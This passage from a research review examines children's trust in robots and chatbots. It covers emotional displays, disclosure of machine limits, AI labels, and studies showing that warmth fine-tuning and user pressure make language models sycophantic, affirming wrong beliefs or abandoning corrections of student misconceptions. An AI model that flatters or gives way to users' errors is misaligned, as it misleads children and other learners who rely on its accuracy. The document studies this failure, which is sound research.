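van Straten and colleagues also varied whether the robot confided in the children. With some, it kept to plain facts about itself. With others, it said that it didn't usually talk about such things, and then revealed a weakness, such as that the researchers would replace it if it began to malfunction. Confiding had no effect on trust or closeness, and it slightly lowered children's opinion of how well the robot understood feelings. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which high-school students did feel closer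 to, and trust more, a robot that gradually revealed worry, embarrassment, stress and loneliness. Teenagers may respond more to confidences than younger children do, or it may matter that the earlier robot expressed feelings while the one in Amsterdam described mechanical limitations. The Amsterdam robot also stood completely still throughout, so it can't have looked very upset about being replaced.

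### Faces and manners

In *The effects of robot facial emotional expressions and gender on child-robot interaction*, Cameron, Millings and colleagues (2018) had fifty-nine children with an average age of seven and a half play Simon Says at a British museum with Zeno, a child-like robot with a flexible rubber face. On one day, the robot's expressions matched its comments on how the child was doing, and on the next day its face stayed neutral. Boys who met the expressive robot showed more positive emotion and liked it more than boys who met the neutral one, but girls responded similarly to both.

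The difference between boys and girls is intriguing, but only 23 girls took part, and Cameron and colleagues think the robot's male appearance may have mattered. Children who came on the same day all met the same version of the robot, so other differences between the days could have influenced the results. The game also involved no claims about the world that a child could believe or doubt.

A robot can also seem warm because of its manners. SWPS University in Poland describes an experiment by its researchers Konrad Maj, Ariadna Gołębicka and Zuzanna Siwińska with 251 children aged 7 to 12. Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, imitated animals. When someone then tried to photograph it, the robot either responded politely or firmly told them not to. Almost all the children replied politely to the polite robot, and most were polite to the commanding one too. Children were more likely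 to attribute human qualities to the polite robot, and younger children and girls did this more often.

The researchers suggest that adapting a robot's manner to a child could increase engagement and potentially help learning. That may be right, but the experiment measured how children replied and how human they thought the robot was, not what they learned. In the experiments by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, seeming more like a child was not enough to make a robot more believable. Children rated the mind, heart and body robots as equally similar to themselves, but older children still preferred the names the mind robot gave.

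### What an expressive voice does for learning

The best evidence of a benefit from displayed emotion comes from Tega, the robot that read to children of about five in either a lively or a flat voice. After the story, Kory Westlund and colleagues asked the children to retell it to a toucan puppet that had slept through it, and tested them on six words. Children recognised about the same number of words with either voice (3.8 with the lively one and 4.2 with the flat one, a difference that could be due to chance).

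The voice did seem to affect how much of the story children absorbed and remembered. Those who had heard the lively voice used an average of 6.7 of the robot's own phrases in their retellings, compared with 4.5 for the other children. Four to six weeks later, the researchers asked some of the children to tell the story again. The table shows the average length of each retelling for the 29 children with usable recordings of both.

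| Robot's voice | First retelling | Four to six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Lively | 173 words | 169 words |
| Flat | 211 words | 125 words |

The group that heard the flat voice began with longer stories than the lively group and ended with shorter ones, so having more talkative children in the lively group doesn't explain the later difference. A difference in English can't explain it either, because the lively group had more children who were still learning English, which should have put it at a disadvantage. Software that analysed children's faces also found more concentration, surprise and engagement among those who heard the lively voice, although both groups looked towards the robot equally often.

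These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is modest. Kory Westlund and colleagues call their study exploratory. They compared the groups on many measures, and several differences were only just statistically significant. The children said they liked both versions of the robot very much, and most gave it the highest rating, so the study could have detected a difference in liking only if the flat voice had really put them off.

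It is good for children to repeat a tutor's phrases weeks later, as long as the phrases are correct. Tega said nothing false, so the experiment can't show whether children would also have remembered more of its errors. Suppose a lively voice leads a child to absorb 70% of a tutor's statements instead of 60%, whether true or false. If the tutor makes 100 statements and 95 are right, the child gains 9.5 more true beliefs and 0.5 more false ones. If only 75 are right, she gains 7.5 more true beliefs and 2.5 more false ones. The acceptance gap is zero with either voice, because she absorbs truths and errors at the same rate.

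On these assumptions, a lively voice does more good in an accurate tutor than in an inaccurate one. The voice would be more worrying if it increased belief in errors more than belief in truths, perhaps by making a child less likely to check, or if training a chatbot to be warm made its answers less accurate.

An experiment with AI tutors suggests that the effects of warmth may also depend on what kind of learning we measure. Wang and Deng (2026), in *When Warmth Hurts Learning*, varied a tutor's sociability and its agency, which usually means how much it seems to act on its own intentions. Sociability helped learners remember the material, and agency helped them apply it to new problems. But learners whose tutor had both qualities were worse at applying what they learned. Companies tend to want both in a tutor, so this result would matter if it held for children. The abstract doesn't give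 the number of participants or their ages, so the result isn't evidence about seven-year-olds.

### Liking, learning, trust and belief

The experiments measured different things, as the table shows. "Choice of claim" means that two robots disagreed and the child chose whose answer to accept. "False claims" means that the researchers measured how often children accepted untrue statements.

| Experiment | Ages | Liking or closeness | Learning or memory | Stated trust | Choice of claim | False claims |
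|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi | 6–9 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | 11–15 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Breazeal and colleagues | 3–5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kory Westlund and colleagues | 4–7 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| van Straten and colleagues | 7–10 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cameron and colleagues | Average 7.6 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
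| Maj and colleagues, as described by SWPS University | 7–12 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Wang and Deng | Not given | No | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the eight experiments measured how often children accepted false claims. Two had children choose between conflicting names, but the names were made up, so neither choice was wrong. Without testing both true and false claims, researchers can't calculate how much more often children accept true claims than false ones, or tell whether a display of feeling makes that difference smaller.

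We can't assume that children believe the machines they like. Children liked the responsive and unresponsive robots equally but tended to believe the responsive one. They thought the heart robot was nicer than the body robot but believed them equally often. A company that surveys children about how much they like its tutor will therefore learn little about whether they believe its mistakes.

Stated trust may be a better guide to what young people do. In *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot*, Charles, Sauer and colleagues had 224 Australian students with an average age of 16.8 try two chatbots that offered help with problems such as cyberbullying. With each chatbot, 63% of the students clicked on a support link that it recommended, and those who clicked reported considerably more trust in it. But the links led to relevant support services, so the study doesn't show whether students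 who trusted a chatbot more would also have followed a bad recommendation.

The guessing game with the apologetic robot comes closest to testing displayed feeling together with false claims, but the children found out about each mistake within seconds.

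## What telling children about the machine does to their trust

If a robot seems to care about a child but can't, an adult could tell her so. Disclosure means telling a child that the source is a machine and what it lacks or cannot do. The "transparent" chatbot did this by denying that it had feelings, and adolescents felt less close to it than to the one that claimed to care.

Earlier attempts to show children that a robot is a machine had made little difference. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) describes studies in which researchers let children control a robot, showed them how people program it, or introduced it as a machine instead of a friend. Children still felt companionship towards the robot or credited it with feelings and free will. They don't seem to find it contradictory that something people build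 and control could also have a mind. Van Straten and colleagues therefore tried telling children directly what a robot can't think or feel.

### Three experiments from Amsterdam

In the first experiment, 144 children aged eight and nine, from six Dutch primary schools, each spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot. The robot chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she added harmless facts, such as that every colour comes in many kinds. With the other half, she explained what the robot lacked. After the robot asked for the child's favourite colour, for example, she said machines don't like or dislike anything. The robot used the same script with both groups.

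During some of the interruptions, the experimenter demonstrated the robot's limits. She had the child answer "pizza" when the robot's program contained only sentences about fries and pancakes, and pointed out that it couldn't respond properly. She also turned the robot round, and it went on talking to nobody. These children both heard about the robot's limits and saw it fail, so the experiment can't show how much effect the explanation alone would have had.

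On a scale from 1 to 5, the explanations lowered children's belief that the robot could think, choose and have emotions from 3.53 to 1.60. The questions closely followed what the experimenter had just said, so part of this drop shows only that the children had listened. But scores on a second set of questions, such as whether NAO was "a kind of person", also fell a lot, from 3.53 to 2.22. Trust fell from 4.33 to 3.89 and closeness from 3.89 to 3.75, though the change in closeness could be due to chance.

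The trust scores also varied much more, with the standard deviation rising from 0.53 to 0.94. Disclosure probably made some children much warier and left others about as trusting as before, but the averages don't show which children became warier.

In the second experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told children that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. The third, *The wizard and I* (2022), tested two other kinds of openness. Robots in such studies often have a hidden human operator, and the researchers revealed this to only some of the children. They also varied whether the robot described itself. The table compares the results.

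| Children | What they learned | View of the robot | Closeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 aged 8–9 | From an adult: it can't think, feel or want anything | Less human-like | No reliable change | Fell |
| 276 aged 8–10 | From the robot: it is a machine without human psychological capacities | Less human-like | Fell | Fell |
| 168 aged 7–10 | A person was operating it | Less human-like and less autonomous | No reliable change | No reliable change |
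| The same 168 | From the robot: a description of itself | Less similar to the child | No reliable change | No reliable change |

What children were told probably explains most of the difference in trust. In both experiments where trust fell, they learned that the robot did not have a humanlike mind. Self-description, as van Straten and colleagues use the term, means sharing facts about oneself, which needn't include failings. Learning about the operator gives children less reason to credit the robot itself, but it also tells them that a capable adult is responsible for what the robot says, so they might reasonably trust it as much as before.

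A small sample is a less likely explanation. If about half of the 168 children learned about the operator, the third experiment had a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect on trust as large as the one in the first experiment. But it had only about an even chance of detecting an effect half that size, so a modest effect remains possible.

Closeness is harder to explain. After the first experiment, van Straten and colleagues suggested that children's friendly feelings don't depend on how human they think a robot is, since children of this age also feel close to animals, television characters and imaginary companions. The second experiment counts against this. Perhaps a child can ignore an adult who says her new friend has no feelings, but finds it harder when the friend says so. Closeness may also have fallen slightly both times. If the true drop was only the 0.14 points seen in the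 first experiment, a study of that size would detect it about one time in five.

*Transparent robots* also reports that anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a machine, mediated the disclosure's effects on trust and closeness. Children who heard the disclosure thought the robot was less human-like, and those who thought so trusted it less and felt less close to it. Yet in *The wizard and I*, revealing the operator lowered anthropomorphism without lowering trust. The drop may have been too small to matter, or trust may depend more on particular human qualities, such as caring about the child, than on acting independently. The mediation result is also weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers randomly assigned who heard the disclosure but not how human each child thought the robot was. A child who enjoyed the session might have given high ratings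 for everything.

### Lower trust and calibrated trust

Even if children trust machines too much, a drop in trust improves calibration only if their acceptance of wrong statements falls more than their acceptance of right ones. Suppose that children accept 90% of a tutor's right statements and 60% of its wrong ones, an average of 75% if they hear equal numbers of each. Suppose also that telling them about the machine lowers the average to 60%. The table shows three ways this could happen.

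| | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 90% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Both lose equally | 75% | 45% | 0.30 |
| Wrong statements lose more | 85% | 35% | 0.50 |
| Right statements lose more | 65% | 55% | 0.10 |

If a real tutor is right 95% of the time, an equal loss of trust in its true and false statements hurts the child more than it helps her. Over 100 statements, she misses about 14 more true statements and avoids being misled by less than one more false one.

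None of the three experiments measured whether children believed particular claims. In the first, children rated whether they could trust NAO, whether it was honest and trustworthy, and whether it could keep a secret. The robot gave them riddles, a story and a dance, but no series of true and false claims to accept or reject. The other two also measured trust, closeness and perceptions of the robot.

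There is little reason to expect general disclosure alone to widen the acceptance gap. "Robots have no feelings" is equally true when the dinosaur says "iron" and when it says "neon", so it doesn't help the child tell which answer is right. Hedging every answer has the same problem. Disclosure might help indirectly, if a child who knows she is talking to a machine checks more or relies more on her own knowledge. Her acceptance would then fall more for errors she could catch than for true answers. This would help with spelling "apple" but not with a question about the Milky Way, unless she looked up the answer.

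Children in the first experiment also heard about several missing abilities together, including intelligence and emotion. These two may affect belief differently, since older children preferred the "mind" robot's names for objects to the "heart" robot's. Telling a child that a robot can't think could make her doubt its facts, while telling her that it can't feel might only make her less willing to share a secret. The script's line that robots can only say what is in their computer could even increase children's trust if it made NAO sound like an encyclopedia.

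Much of that script would be wrong for a talking toy that runs on a language model. The experimenter told children that they couldn't really talk to NAO because it couldn't react to whatever came into their heads. A chatbot can talk about pizza for as long as a child likes. Van Straten and colleagues expected that technical progress might change what counts as transparent information. An honest disclosure today would have to explain the harder idea that a machine can follow what a child says, answer fluently and still be wrong.

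### "I", "the system" and a voice

Some designers and regulators hope to use the machine's wording to show children that it is a machine. In England, for example, government guidance is that conversational AI tools for learning should not call themselves "I". The best evidence on this wording comes from adults. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, studied 1,530 Americans aged 18 to 78 who used a simulated language model. The model called itself either "I" or "The system" and answered either in text alone or in text and speech.

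Hills and Henkel (2026) report in *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?* that the pronoun made no difference to how human-like or trustworthy the chatbot seemed. The study had enough participants that it should have detected quite a small effect. But according to the full article, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, people of all ages rated the chatbot as more human-like and its information as more accurate when it spoke.

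This second effect is more worrying than the first because a synthetic voice is no evidence that an answer is right. But higher accuracy ratings don't show whether the voice made people more likely to accept errors in particular.

These adults already knew what a language model was, or had at least encountered a few talking machines. A five-year-old might respond differently to "I", especially after months with the same toy. Still, the pronoun seems unlikely to be the main problem. If Bondu called itself "the system", its claim "I'm real as your friend" would sound stranger but be no truer. A rule against voices would address the larger effect in adults, but it would also exclude children who can't yet read.

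### Labels for AI posts and pictures

Older children are told that something is AI mostly through labels on social media. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested such labels with 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in a county town in Henan, China. Each student saw six replies by AI bots to other people's posts and six news posts, half real and half fake, with AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, a second saw simple ones, such as "Image is AI-generated", and a third saw more detailed ones. The detailed labels for pictures also explained that the AI had learned from many images and included a request to "carefully discern".

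The simple label made students trust the bots more and want to interact with them more, but trust the news posts less. The detailed label did not reliably change trust in the bots, though it made students less willing to share the news. In interviews, some students said that a label on a reply reduced their uncertainty about who was speaking, while a label on news worked as a warning.

The bots' replies were mostly conversation. For example, when a user wrote that courage becomes more precious with age, the bot agreed with a joke about food. Trusting such a reply is very different from believing a factual claim. The news posts come closer to testing whether students' trust was calibrated, since some were true and some false. But the pictures were AI-generated in both cases, so the label was no guide to whether the events had happened, and a student who distrusted every labelled post would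 have rejected the true stories too. Chen and colleagues found no quantitative evidence that the truth of the posts affected students' trust or willingness to interact.

The interviews suggest that labels can encourage two errors. Students tended to doubt labelled material too much and to assume that unlabelled AI material came from people. The second error is a particular risk when labelling is incomplete, because students may take a missing label as a sign that a post came from a person.

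Chen and colleagues recommend simple labels for light internet users and brief explanations for heavy users, partly because heavy users who saw the explanations reported greater trust in AI. This recommendation treats greater trust as a benefit, but trust is beneficial only if the AI deserves it. The study was also small for such fine distinctions. Only 54 students gave usable questionnaires, about 18 per group, and the researchers tested many outcomes.

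### Lessons about how AI works

Unlike a label, which takes a second to read, a lesson can give children time to watch a chatbot go wrong and ask why. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* describes chatbot-building workshops that did this with 115 American learners. The 76 second- and third-graders had an hour a day for 13 days, the 24 learners aged 10 to 13 attended a two-day camp, and the 15 aged 14 to 18 met online for five sessions.

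The platform also produced errors on purpose. If a learner had given a chatbot vague or inconsistent instructions, the software could rewrite its reply so that it stayed fluent but became false, without telling the learner. The rewriting stopped once the instructions were good enough. This ensured that learners met convincing mistakes, but they may also have concluded that a well-instructed chatbot stops making things up, which isn't true of real ones. One learner in the 10–13 group added a rule to always double-check information. The learner thought it "helped a lot" because the chatbot's displayed reasoning then included the words "double check the information", which the chatbot could have produced without checking anything.

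In surveys before and after the workshop, the two older groups' awareness that chatbots make things up rose by 0.5 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence that they could build a trustworthy chatbot rose by a full point. These are self-ratings with no comparison group, and the study doesn't report whether learners accepted fewer false answers afterwards. If confidence grows faster than the ability to spot errors, a lesson could leave children more trusting of the chatbots they build. The learners were also no less likely after the workshop to say that they sometimes treat chatbots as if they had human feelings or thoughts.

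Of 34 hobby chatbots from 10- to 13-year-olds, ten were wrong or nonsensical by design, and some children this age called deliberately wrong chatbots trustworthy. One child defended both a "false GPT" and a "science GPT" because "they both do what they're meant to do". There is some sense in this, just as a magician can rely on a marked deck of cards. The child knew that the false GPT's answers were false, so nobody had been fooled.

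Another child in this age group had turned the false chatbot's confidence and assertiveness "way up", but chose medium confidence for a schoolwork chatbot so that it would accept corrections. The child evidently understood that sounding sure and being right are different things. The remarks therefore show more about what children mean by "trustworthy" than about what they would believe. Problems arise when somebody else uses a chatbot without knowing its purpose, as a child with a commercial toy does. If the manufacturer built the toy to keep her talking, it may do that well and still be a poor source on chemistry.

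Many of the chatbots didn't deserve much trust, even by the children's own standard. The researchers used an AI model to grade 1,568 messages from 61 chatbots built by the two older groups, and only 45% of the messages adequately fitted the chatbot's stated purpose. The hobby chatbots built by 10- to 13-year-olds followed their designs least well.

Younger children sometimes judged the character instead of the information. According to one teacher, a pupil said the class couldn't trust a chatbot based on a character from a shared story because the character had eaten a whole picnic. The oldest learners cared more about whether a chatbot explained its limits. On a scale from 1 to 3, they set this openness at 2.59, compared with 2.28 for the middle group and 2.18 for the youngest. The groups also had different lessons in different settings, so age may not be the reason for the difference.

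Other lessons have changed children's trust more directly. The paper cites work by Druga and Ko (2021), in which children who trained their own machine-learning models became more sceptical of what smart devices could do. Like general disclosure, general scepticism can lead a child to reject at least as many true answers as false ones. Van Brummelen and colleagues (2023) found that children's trust shifted most when they learned where a conversational agent gets its information. Learning about sources may be more useful for calibration, since sources differ from one answer to the next. A child who learns to ask where an answer came from can give more weight to one drawn from her physics textbook than to one with no source.

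The workshop's researchers also propose a lesson in which children compare a "nice" chatbot that gives wrong answers with a "cold" one that gives right ones. Unlike a general warning, the lesson would make children choose between friendliness and accuracy while they can see which chatbot is right. The researchers have not yet tested whether it changes how children reason.

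## Tests of the models: whether a warm manner costs accuracy

A lesson that pairs a nice, wrong chatbot with a cold, right one could mislead children if real chatbots don't follow that pattern. Warmth helps a child decide whom to believe only if warm informants are right more often than cold ones. A designer can choose a chatbot's manner separately from its accuracy, so warmth might be no guide to whether the chatbot is right. Recent experiments raise a worse possibility, that making a chatbot warmer also makes it wrong more often.

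### Five models trained to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five language models, meaning they trained finished models a little further on new examples. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to keep every fact while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, as if it were writing to "a trusted friend".

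The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. All date from 2024 and are several generations older than the leading models now in use, although a cheap toy may still run on a similar model.

The researchers asked the original and warm versions the same questions, taken from standard sets on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, an original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and cited declassified documents in support of the escape.

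According to the paper's abstract, warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, but most of the averages in the paper are below that range. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions did worse by 8.6 points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote, as the table shows.

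| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion (average of sadness, anger and happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's wrong belief. This is a form of sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of the truth. But the warm models made about seven points more errors even when the user expressed no belief, so sycophancy accounts for only about four points of the 11-point gap.

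If the result for sadness carries over to tutoring, a warm tutor would be least reliable with a child who is miserable about her homework. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this, since they added stock sentences to questions meant for adults.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on widely used tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A company that ran only those tests would probably have concluded that its warmer chatbot was as accurate as before.

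### Warmth or just more training?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the new examples contain. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Instructing a model to be warm, without training, also tended to cause errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

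Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that to separate the effect of warmth from that of the training data, researchers need a comparison model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, either with ChatGPT's original replies or with warm rewrites. Both studies used the same question sets on trivia, misconceptions and medicine. Average accuracy across those sets and the three models fell by 6.3 percentage points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so warmth did no additional damage to factual accuracy in these models.

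Both findings could be right. Shi and colleagues' models had about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and were trained on roughly ten times as many conversations as the other study's. That much training may have lowered accuracy enough to hide any effect of tone. The cold models in the other study were larger and had less training, so the training itself may have lowered their accuracy less. Neither study compared original, warm and cold replies in the same model, which would be needed to settle the question.

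Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Even when every reply was warm, average accuracy on the three factual sets fell by only about half a point. Models can evidently be trained to reply warmly without losing much factual knowledge.

But a model can have the right answer available and still not give it. On a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, scored from 0 to 1, the warm versions did worse than the originals in all three cases:

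| Model | Original | Warm in every reply | Tone adapted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The adapted version was warm about emotional problems, direct about mathematics and firm with users who wanted agreement. It did better than the uniformly warm version every time, which suggests that indiscriminate warmth can make a model less honest even when the model loses little knowledge. The evidence is limited because this test has only 125 questions and the firm replies may have taught the models to disagree as well as to sound firm.

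*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another training method, which made models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss of accuracy on a general-knowledge test. In the Oxford experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues showed that one common and cheap method, which a small toy company might well use, can unintentionally make models less accurate. The experiment doesn't show that warmth and accuracy can't coexist, and they don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect.

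### Sycophancy in current models

Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford experiment on the leading models of 2026, but researchers have tested how such models combine honesty with kindness. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user send each of eight models five messages that pressed for agreement or praise. Another model then judged whether the replies were sycophantic and, separately, whether they appropriately acknowledged the user's feelings and choices.

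With ordinary instructions, the models showed sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Telling them to put accuracy first made them much less sycophantic, but often cold. The researchers then wrote instructions that asked for both honesty and proportionate warmth. The table shows the failure rates for two of the models.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: mishandled feelings | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: mishandled feelings |
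|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Honest and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

The third set of instructions removed most of the sycophancy without making the models cold, so much of the trade-off is avoidable. Some of it remains, since both models were still more sycophantic than when instructed to put accuracy first. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so the results may not be as good elsewhere. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't measure how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

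Users' preferences give companies a reason to accept some sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises research in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the affirming responses. After an update made GPT-4o too agreeable in 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its pre-launch tests had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. A tutoring company that tuned its chatbot to children's ratings could easily make the same mistake.

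Anthropic has described the trade-off between warmth and accuracy in its own models. In late 2025 it had three models continue old conversations in which earlier models might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, compared with 10% for the larger Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes the difference to training that encouraged Haiku to push back, though testers sometimes found the pushback excessive.

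Developers have since made some progress. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance. OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in 2025 and reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests, according to *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* in Tom's Guide. These are companies' reports on their own products, but they suggest that a model's warmth and its sycophancy can change separately.

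### Tutors that agree with their students

Sycophancy is especially harmful in a tutor because students are often wrong. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, asked five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a student's guess, such as "Is it C?" With the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, a wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points and a right one raised it by almost as much. The larger models were less easily swayed. All five models are now old, but the results show that the same tutor can be more accurate for a student who already has the answer than for one who needs it.

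In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested two somewhat newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as tutors. A simulated student stated a misconception about a subject such as physics or economics, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back in one of three ways. The researchers then graded the tutor's second reply. A gentle or cautious reply counted as a success if it still corrected the misconception.

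| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced jargon that didn't fit the question | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appealed to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor not to say they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Each tutor gave way about 14% of the time overall, but the true rate may be higher. Two models graded the replies first, and Kasneci and Kasneci settled the cases where the models disagreed. They also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and found that the tutor had given way in ten. If that proportion held for all the replies that passed, the overall rate would be about 23%.

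The last row matters most for an affectionate tutor. A child who says "please don't tell me I'm wrong" is asking for comfort, and a good teacher can give it and still explain the mistake. Claude did this more reliably than GPT-5.2. Claude was also more easily misled by jargon, but few seven-year-olds will use it.

Students may not notice when a tutor is being sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, to find faults in machine-learning models. With the more sycophantic chatbot, they kept more of their misconceptions and followed bad advice more often. Yet they relied on both to a similar degree overall and may not have realised that sycophancy was affecting them.

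### Warmth as a cue to accuracy

An invented example shows what happens to a child who prefers a warm tutor that is less accurate. She asks two tutors the same 100 questions. The warm tutor gets 20 wrong and the plain one gets 10 wrong. When they disagree, she sides with the warm tutor 70% of the time. If the tutors' errors are independent, she accepts the following numbers of errors on average:

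| Who is wrong | Questions | Errors accepted if she prefers the warm tutor | Errors accepted if she chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the warm tutor | 18 | 12.6 | 9 |
| Only the plain tutor | 8 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 15 |

She accepts an error on 17% of questions, compared with 15% if she had tossed a coin and 10% if she had always followed the plain tutor. If the tutors' error rates were swapped, the same preference would lower her errors to 13%. Whether her preference helps or hurts depends on how accurate warm tutors are, which she can't tell from their warmth.

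Compared with choosing at random, a child's error rate rises by (p − 0.5) × (e_warm − e_plain), where p is how often she sides with the warm tutor and e_warm and e_plain are the tutors' error rates. With p at 0.7 and the average gap of 7.4 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found on plain questions, the increase is 0.2 × 7.4, or about 1.5 extra errors per 100 questions. This estimate may be too high, because the 70% matches how often preschoolers sided with a nice man over a nasty one, and a plain tutor should put them off less than a nasty man.

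A warm tutor's errors harm a child more if she has no other tutor. If she believes everything her tutor says, she accepts 20 errors from the warm tutor instead of 10 from the plain one, whether or not she likes warmth. For most children, then, a warm tutor's lower accuracy would matter more than their preference for warmth.

Sycophancy can also distort how children judge a tutor's accuracy, which is a better cue than warmth. By about five, children rely heavily on whether an informant has been right, and they judge this by what they already know. Suppose a child believes that whales are fish and her tutor agrees. Checking the tutor against her own knowledge is sensible, but here it gives her more reason to believe the tutor about chemistry too. If the tutor had corrected her, she might have counted the correction as a mistake.

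## Children using tutors, toys and chatbots outside the laboratory

Experiments show what children do when a researcher arranges for a machine to be wrong. They can't show how often children ask machines about things that matter to them, who else is in the room, or whether the children come back the next day. Researchers can learn some of this from surveys and observation, but they rarely know whether the machine's answers were right, so they often can't tell whether a child was right to trust it.

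### What children use chatbots for

About eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from an Irish online-safety group, gives more detail:

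- 81% of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months.
- 53% of these users had used one for schoolwork or homework.
- 9% of them had used one for company or someone to talk to.

Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of children who use chatbots use them daily. It also applies the 81% figure to ages 11 to 17, rather than 8 to 17, so it's unclear how many of the youngest children use chatbots. If the 81% covers ages 8 to 17, about 28% of children who are online use a chatbot every day, 43% use one for schoolwork and 7% for company.

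Other surveys found lower use. In May, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reported that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI. Forrest (2026), in *What UK Teenagers think in 2026*, reports that 60% of the 2,087 teenagers interviewed by the polling company Survation currently use generative AI. Growth over the year may explain some of the difference. But the 81% also includes children who used a chatbot only once in six months, who might not say they "currently" use AI, and it leaves out children who aren't online.

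We learn more about trust from what children use chatbots for than from the totals. Schoolwork is one of the few uses in which a child may eventually find out whether the answer was right, because a teacher marks it. This feedback is much weaker than the buzzer that followed each wrong answer in the guessing game with NAO, because the mark arrives days later, covers the whole piece of work and may not show which mistake came from the chatbot. Nobody marks the answers to other questions, including those about the news. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children’s Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that about one in five American teenagers aged 13 to 17 get news from chatbots.

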